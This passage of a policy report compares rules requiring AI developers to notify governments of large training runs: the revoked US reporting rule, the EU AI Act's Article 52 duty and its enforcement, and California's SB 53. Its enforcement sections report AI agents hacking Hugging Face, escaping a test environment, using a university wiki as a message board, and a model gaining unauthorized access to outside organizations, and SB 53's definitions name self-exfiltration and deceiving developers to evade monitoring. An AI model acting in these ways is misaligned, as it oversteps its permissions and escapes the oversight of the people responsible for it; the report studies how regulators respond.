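The earliest was a proposed requirement that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training very large models. BIS published it on January 29, 2024, more than seven months before the reporting rule, and comments closed on April 29. It was still a proposal when Biden left office 266 days later. Unlike the reporting rule, it also rested on an order on foreign cyberattacks that Trump had signed in January 2021. The revocation therefore removed the legal basis for reporting the training of large models, but not for identifying customers in general. On March 17, 2025, the White House also reported the revocation to Congress under emergency-powers law, in *House Document 119-28* (White House,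 2025), presumably because the cloud provisions had relied on those powers.

BIS moved much faster with the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and added a control on model weights. It issued the rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments on it. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the inauguration, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On May 13, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*.

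The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule took longer and was still unfinished in mid-March 2026, ten months after the government announced it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) linked this submission to the planned repeal. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that a draft withdrawn the same day would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Both accounts apparently concern the same document, which may have combined the repeal with a replacement.

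The Trump administration planned to finalize another interim rule from January 2025, with changes that companies had requested, according to *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That rule created lists of trusted chip designers and service providers, and introduced reporting requirements for certain higher-risk chip customers. BIS had issued it in the same month and by the same procedure as the Diffusion Rule, so procedure alone can't explain why one was dropped and the other kept. The new administration presumably regarded the lists as useful and the Diffusion Rule as a burden on American exporters.

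### Whether a quicker route would have saved the reporting rule

BIS could have published its draft alongside the survey in January 2024. A 30-day comment period would then have left 330 days before the inauguration instead of 101. That would probably have been enough time for a final rule and at least one round of notices, although the cloud proposal also started early and was not finalized.

An interim rule would have been even faster, but harder to justify. The Defense Production Act generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation, with an exception for temporary rules in urgent circumstances. BIS would have had to explain the urgency when, by its own account, almost no existing model exceeded the threshold. BIS could also have avoided rulemaking by repeating the survey every few months, which would have kept the information current with very little new legal work.

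Any of these routes could have produced more reports under Biden, but it might not have lasted under Trump. Officials could have ended repeat surveys by not sending the next one. A final rule would have been harder to remove, since BIS would normally have needed another round of public comment to repeal it. But Order 14179 told agencies to grant exemptions while they worked on repeal, and BIS could have stopped sending follow-up questions. If BIS had finalized the rule late in 2024, Congress could also have struck it down by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act.

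The reporting rule would probably have ended in 2025 either way, because Order 14179 described policies made under the old order as barriers to American innovation. It might have survived, though, because industry groups had asked only for a lighter version, and a system already running with 15 or fewer companies would have been cheap to keep. It might also have stayed on the books unenforced, as the Diffusion Rule did for months, and been available when the administration became more interested in advanced models in 2026. Only a statute would have prevented a new president from ending the reporting duty without Congress.

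### The federal position in December 2026

No federal law or regulation in force appears to require a developer to tell the government about a training run. The Trump administration has instead built what it describes as a voluntary system for finished models.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Miami Herald, the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. The order asked agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could submit a frontier model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organizations given early access. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

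The framework also replaces the compute threshold with a classified benchmarking process, which agencies use to assess a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". This targets dangerous abilities more directly than counting operations does. But officials can run benchmarks only on a model that exists, whereas under the 2024 draft developers would have reported runs they were still planning. Developers also can't calculate in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold.

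Officials finished the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. If companies feel unable to refuse, the framework may influence them more than the quarterly reports would have. But outsiders can't confirm this, and a company that refused would have broken no published rule.

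Other federal arrangements are also voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

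In December, the six signatories added deadlines to the accord. Each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Outside auditors could provide the independent check that both the survey and the draft rule lacked, but none of the dated commitments includes notifying the government of a training run.

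Congress has considered binding duties throughout the year but has passed none. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

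Three stronger proposals were under consideration by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before release, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies. SAFE would also let CAISI limit the growth of a model's capabilities or of the "inputs" to its development. The comparison mentions no separate duty to report training runs, but computing power would presumably be one such input, so enforcing a limit on it could require companies to disclose their training plans.

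Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 expires and would have to be reintroduced. If SAFE is enacted, most of its provisions would take effect 18 months later, a wait about 100 days longer than the time Executive Order 14110 was in force.

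## The European Union's duty to notify at 10^25 operations

The EU wrote its reporting duty into a statute before asking companies to report anything. This took much longer than the American survey, but no single leader could cancel the duty afterwards. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission of any new general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to notify it. It has never said how many notices it has received.

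### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 powers

The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. Its draft regulated AI systems mainly according to their use, for instance in hiring or policing, and contained no compute threshold. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The European Parliament and the member states introduced the 10^25 threshold in their political deal of December 2023. The text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed in February 2024 already included the two-week deadline for notices, in nearly its final wording.

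| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including the threshold | 962 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 236 |
| August 2, 2025 | The duty to notify becomes applicable | 366 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | 365 |
| August 2, 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 must comply | 365 |

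The European deal came only 40 days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. But the duty to notify began to apply 602 days after the deal, more than six months after President Trump had revoked the order.

Most of those 602 days were a planned wait. Lawmakers gave companies a year between the Act's entry into force and their first obligations for general-purpose models. They also chose to delay enforcement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that under Article 113 the obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission's supervisory and fining powers were held back for another year.

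Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on July 8, 2026, less than four weeks before the enforcement powers were due to start. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the duty to notify, the start of enforcement or the 2027 date for older models. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists no delay for general-purpose models, and the consolidated text of Article 52 shows no amendment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out during the negotiations that the proposed delay did not directly affect the powers over model providers.

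### How a model enters the category

Article 51 sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is for the model to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring these directly would be difficult, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The second is for the European Commission to designate the model because it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model below the threshold can be classified only by designation, and its developer has no duty to notify unless the model actually has high-impact capabilities. In practice, the Commission does not expect developers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it, according to its answers to frequently asked questions.

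Under Article 52, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can attach arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, such as evidence that it is less capable than the leading models. This should get easier for a run just over the threshold as the leading models improve, because the comparison is with the most advanced models and not with a fixed standard. Safety measures generally don't help the argument. In the Commission's view, a model that could assist with a cyberattack but usually refuses to still presents the risk, though a smaller one.

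The burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the category. If it accepts them, the extra obligations end at that point. They apply until then, so a developer has little reason to file a weak objection just to gain time.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notice from the developer. It may do so when it discovers a model that the developer failed to report, on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission gives capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons, and must wait another six months after a refusal.

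The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This list is the only part of the procedure that would show the public which models the threshold covers.

### When a developer "knows"

The words "or it becomes known that it will be met" are meant to start the two-week notification period before a model passes 10^25 operations. According to Recital 112 of the Act, developers can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because a large run takes "considerable planning", a phrase from the Commission's guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

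In its guidelines, the Commission goes further than the recital by expecting developers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run starts. A developer whose estimate exceeds the threshold then knows the model will cross it, and has two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that waits until training actually crosses the threshold takes a legal risk.

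A company can also learn long after pre-training that it will cross the threshold. Suppose it pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, expected to stop there, and sent no notice. Six months later, its managers approve a round of reinforcement learning that will use another 2 × 10^24. Later training by the same company counts toward the total, which will reach 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks for notifying therefore start when the managers approve the round.

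### One run under Article 52

To illustrate the timing, suppose a company plans to train a model for the European market in early 2026 with 4 × 10^25 operations, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 run. Using 16,384 H100 chips at the speed Meta achieved, it would perform about 5.7 × 10^23 operations a day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | The company reserves its chips and estimates the run at 4 × 10^25 operations |
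| January 26 | Its notice is due |
| February 2 | Training starts |
| February 19 | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| March 5 | The notice would be due if the two weeks began only at the crossing |
| April 13 | Training ends |
| June 8 | The company releases the model in the EU |
| August 2 | The Commission gains the power to fine |

Under its own reading, the Commission learns of the run a week before training starts. If the company instead counted from the day the run crossed 10^25 operations, the notice would be due 38 days later, when the run was about 45% complete, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

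The company could include its arguments against classification in the January notice. But with no model to test yet, it would have to rely on forecasts or results from smaller models. The Commission allows for this by saying it may consider information received after the notice. It may also attach conditions for a later reassessment to its decision. In the meantime, the obligations for models with systemic risk apply from February 19, when the run crosses the threshold.

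Unlike the American draft rule, Article 52 does not include recurring questions. The first notice is short, and the Commission gets details about safety and security through the other obligations.

The company in this example could also have ignored the January deadline without facing an immediate fine, because the whole run, from reserving the chips to releasing the model, took place during the year without enforcement.

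### Who must notify

The Act covers companies outside Europe if they place models on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers have the same duty as European ones. The duty also applies to models that are free of charge or whose parameters are published under an open-source license. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless their model has systemic risk.

A company that modifies another company's model can also become its provider. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3's largest version, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the original has systemic risk and the modifying company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Few modifications were that large when the Commission wrote the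 guidance.

Under a more significant exemption, models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 don't have to comply until August 2, 2027. The Commission also treats all the versions that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. It does this because developers update their models constantly, and nobody has found a good way to decide which changes produce a new one.

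Together, these two rules can exempt a product that looks new. Suppose a developer released a model in May 2025, then trained the same base further and released a much more capable version under another name in October 2026. Under the Act, the new version may count as the May 2025 model, which would give the developer ten more months to comply. The Commission acknowledges that the transitional period may still cover a current release, and that determining whether it does may require technical details the developer hasn't published. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from a list of large recent releases that the Commission should have a notice for each one.

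Models that a company keeps to itself are harder to classify. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the statute, shows that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 52 clearly provides for some notices during development. The two provisions are consistent if the duty applies to models that the developer intends to put on the market, as the example above assumes.

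A laboratory could then train a very large model purely for its own research and perhaps not have to notify the Commission. The Commission narrows this gap by counting internal use as placing on the market, at least where the model is essential to a product or service offered to others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A model that answers customers' questions behind the scenes would clearly count, but it is less clear whether one that only helps researchers design its successor would. This is probably the most serious gap in a regime intended to give early warning, because a company's most capable models may be ones it has not released.

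### The late code of practice

Besides the duty to notify, developers of models with systemic risk have duties under Article 55 to test their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are broad, so the Act provided for a code of practice with specific measures for meeting them. Independent experts drafted the code, with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

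The Act called for the code to be ready by May 2, 2025. The Commission published it 69 days late, on July 10, and published its guidelines on July 18. Companies therefore had 23 days to read the code and 15 days to read the guidelines before the obligations began.

The code's lateness gave developers a fair excuse for struggling with risk assessments, but not for failing to notify. The code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and a company could send a notice under Article 52 without it. The company did need a method for counting compute, which the guidelines supplied on July 18. Before then, some uncertainty was understandable for runs near the threshold, especially about synthetic data, but hardly for a run several times larger.

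OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first companies to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the initial list.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The second objection raises a real question. Because the Commission treats the voluntary code as a way to demonstrate compliance, companies may feel pressure to accept commitments that lawmakers never voted on. But a company that doesn't sign can still comply by other means if it shows that they are adequate. Whether or not it signed, Meta had to give notice of any new model above the threshold, on the same terms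 as everyone else.

### The year without penalties

Until August 2, 2026, the Commission couldn't fine companies or compel them to comply with its requests for information or for access to a model. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that such requests "will become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Until then, the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation for anything beyond what the Act already obliged them to send.

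News coverage sometimes presented the year as extra time to comply. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) said companies had until August 2026 to comply with the legislation. That date was wrong for new models, though it was accurate enough for when companies risked a fine.

The Commission called the notification "straightforward" and told developers to send it "without any further delay". It was more patient with the complicated obligations. If a developer could not carry out all of the code's measures at once, the Commission would give it the benefit of the doubt and help it comply. The Commission also encouraged informal contact while a model was still in training. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to work particularly closely with companies that had signed the code.

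Just before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission reviewed the year in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office had "received information" and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve how they assessed and reduced risks. Most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it. The AI Office called these dialogues its first tool of choice and intended to continue them after August, using its formal powers where talks were not enough.

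This account is plausible but contains very little that anyone could check. It names no company, gives no number of meetings and describes no practice that a developer changed as a result. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, remembers the approach as "very cooperative". That gives some outside support for the account's description of the year's tone, though a company's representative would have little reason to complain about a friendly regulator.

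### Notifications, the list and designations

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not published a count of notifications. Neither its account of the transition year nor its press release on the start of enforcement includes one. The closest it has come is saying that it "received information", soon after a sentence about the duty to notify. That information very likely included at least one notice, because several of the largest developers had signed the code and would have gained almost nothing by hiding models they were about to sell. But the Commission has not confirmed this, and the information could have consisted of safety documents instead.

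The public record is clearer for incident reports. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* refers to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On September 7 the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian university wiki as a message board (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. These reports show that a channel between developers and the AI Office works, but not whether the Commission had heard of the models before training.

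The list of models with systemic risk does not appear to have been published either. In late October 2026, nearly 15 months after Article 52 became applicable, the Commission's page for the article had no link to a list. The Act sets no deadline for the first edition, and the Commission has not explained the delay. There is a good reason to leave out unreleased models, because listing a model on the day its notice arrives could reveal a product that the company had not announced. That reason is much weaker for a model that millions of people already use. Listing such a model would reveal little of value about its training compute, only that it exceeded 10^25 operations, though a company might still object to disclosing even that.

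The Commission has also not announced the designation of any model. This matters less than the missing list, because a model above the threshold enters the category without a designation. Designation is mainly for models below the threshold and for developers that fail to notify. The Commission may have found no such cases, or may not yet have been able to look for them thoroughly. The scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

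### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before their release and restrict access to them. It can also demand documents, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests, or for refusing access to its model.

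On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 developers received requests, according to Cornelißen. One set of requests covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the enforcement powers but did not name the companies.

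The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. This suggests that during the cooperative year the Office had been in contact with the biggest laboratories but not with many smaller developers. Many of these developers presumably have no model above 10^25 operations, so the figure of 30 is weak evidence of how many companies failed to notify.

The Commission became more forceful in September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say then whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

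That became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, the AI Office had first examined documents the companies supplied voluntarily and judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

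Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The companies could obviously cite the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market, since the OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which attacking another company's computers appears to be. The Commission also considers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model with systemic risk to be reportable, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out. But a court would have to decide whether a test becomes a real-world test when the agents leave the test environment without permission. The ruling would also affect notification, because it would help settle how far the Act applies to models still in the laboratory.

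As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no fine and has not said publicly that it is pursuing any company for failing to notify it of a model. The questions it is known to have asked deal with safety practices, copyright and incidents.

There is no public evidence that officials have checked a developer's compute estimate, though by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests give European officials independent evidence of what the models can do, but not of how much compute was used to train them.

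The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, like the one the Future of Life Institute recommended to BIS in 2024. An employee could use it to report a training run that their company had not declared. This may be more useful than any questionnaire for finding such runs, since officials have to suspect something before they know whom to ask.

### Whether the transition year was justified

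The best reason for delaying enforcement by a year was that neither the companies nor the AI Office was ready. Companies received the code and the guidelines less than a month before the deadline, so fining them in August 2025 for an inadequate risk assessment would have been unfair. The AI Office says it used the year to build the structures and skills for enforcement. It would have learned little from demanding access to a model before it had people who could test it, and it might have lost its first court case.

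Informal supervision can also produce better information than formal demands, because engineers who fear a fine will let lawyers write the answers. During the year, developers could discuss an unfinished safety method with the AI Office and change it before release. The Commission intends to keep using dialogues now that it has stronger tools, which suggests that it found them worthwhile.

Critics think the delay left the EU dependent on companies' goodwill as the risks grew. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack, which weakens the complaint somewhat, but both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post. The dissatisfaction continued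 into the autumn. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) describes criticism of both the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

The AI Office's later actions support the critics on one point. OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the companies in closest contact with the Office, yet it found their voluntary documents insufficient once it examined them closely. Before August 2026 it could have asked for more, but neither company would have had to answer.

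The case for waiting is much stronger for the Article 55 duties than for notification. A notice contains an estimate and the method behind it, which a large developer can prepare in a few days. The Commission said there was no reason to delay. Lawmakers could have made failure to notify punishable from August 2025, or perhaps a few months later, and kept the full year's delay for the other duties. Officials would have had a reliable record of large training runs while they were still learning how to evaluate the models.

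It is hard to say how much an earlier penalty would have changed. The largest developers expected to face the same regulator with full powers a year later, and most had signed the code, so they may well have notified on time anyway. A penalty would have mattered more for companies that had refused the code or had little contact with the Commission. The Commission could largely settle the question by publishing how many notices it received before and after August 2, 2026. A sudden rise after that date, without a matching rise in new models, would suggest that some companies had waited until they could be fined.

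## California's disclosure law, SB 53

Like the EU, California uses training compute to decide which developers its law covers, but SB 53 does not require them to report how much compute they used or to tell the state about a training run, whatever its size. They must publish information about their models and safety practices, and report certain risks and incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Its duties took effect 94 days later, on January 1, 2026.

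### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to pass the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of such a run.

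A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a big company therefore has these duties too. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 takes them on only in January 2027.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Developer above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
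| Transparency report, at or before release | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Internal use of models | None | Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | The same |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

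SB 53's penalties apply only to companies making $500 million a year, but some of its duties also cover smaller frontier developers. These developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, although SB 53 itself provides no fine or other way to enforce those duties against them. The news site CalMatters omitted these duties when it wrote in December 2025 that the law only targets companies making $500 million a year.

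### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including deciding when a model's capabilities have become dangerous, protecting unreleased weights, using outside assessors, and managing the risks of internal use. The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

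SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. But a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The law makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as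 the report.

Neither version has to state how much compute the developer used, so even after a release, a reader of the report may not be able to tell whether the model exceeded 10^26 operations or the developer published the report voluntarily.

### What counts as an incident

A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
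- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this behavior.

The developer must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

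Under SB 53, deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has come to harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. This gap is surprising because the security of weights was a central concern of both the US survey and the proposed federal rule. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to the weights, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month.

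*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing SB 53, said that California still needed to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026).

### Penalties and confidentiality

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. The threat of bad publicity probably matters more to most developers than California's fine.

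A large developer can face a penalty for missing or inadequate documents, for failing to report an incident, for departing from its own framework, or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to demand that text, though the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

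The public can't obtain incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports through California's public records law. The Attorney General and Cal OES may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't similarly permit sharing internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them.

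### A model that never leaves the company

The compute threshold reveals little. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on a cluster that peaks at 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, the run takes about 87 days. The company has trained frontier models before, sends Cal OES its summaries at the end of each quarter, and uses the new model only for its own research.

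| Date | Event | What the state learns about the new model |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | The company decides on the run | Nothing |
| February 2 | Training starts | Nothing |
| March 3 | The run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| March 31 | The company sends its quarterly summary, which covers older models | Nothing |
| April 30 | Training ends, and researchers start using the model | Nothing |
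| May 20 | The company finishes assessing the risks of internal use | Nothing |
| June 30 | The company sends its next quarterly summary | A summary of the assessment |

The California Office of Emergency Services first learns of the model 148 days after training starts. Under the draft federal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have received notice by January 15, more than five months earlier.

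SB 53 does not specify the contents of the June summary, so the company could omit the amount of compute and the training dates, and Cal OES might not realize that the model is much larger than its predecessors. The company can also choose a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it tells Cal OES in writing.

The duty also applies to "any assessment" of the risks of internal use, but SB 53 does not directly require a company to make one. That obligation comes from the company's own framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages those risks. A company that promised to assess every model before wide internal use would have to do so, while one that promised an annual review might have nothing to send in June. The 2023 executive order's requirement to report safety tests had a similar weakness.

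The company would not have to tell the public that this model exists, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it with an outside evaluator doesn't count. The company still may not make materially misleading statements about the model's risks.

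SB 53 forbids retaliation against an employee who assesses these risks for telling the Attorney General about them, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. An unannounced training run doesn't break any rule, so SB 53 offers no special protection to an employee who reveals one unless the employee also sees such a danger.

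A company's first large run may be easier to notice than later ones. Starting it makes the company a frontier developer, which must publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. A new framework could therefore be a sign that a first run has begun, though a company might equally publish one before it starts a run. Later runs don't provide this sign.

If the company had revenue of only $400 million, the state would learn even less. The company would not need a framework or have to send summaries of internal use, so Cal OES would hear from it only after a critical safety incident. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could stay in this position for years while training models as large as its competitors'.

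The absence of notices is consistent with the Legislature's main aim, which was to gather evidence about how companies manage risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. But officials can hardly check claims about a model if they don't know it exists.

### From veto to law

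SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report by Bommasani and colleagues became the basis for SB 53.

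| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| June 17, 2025 | The expert group publishes its final report | 261 |
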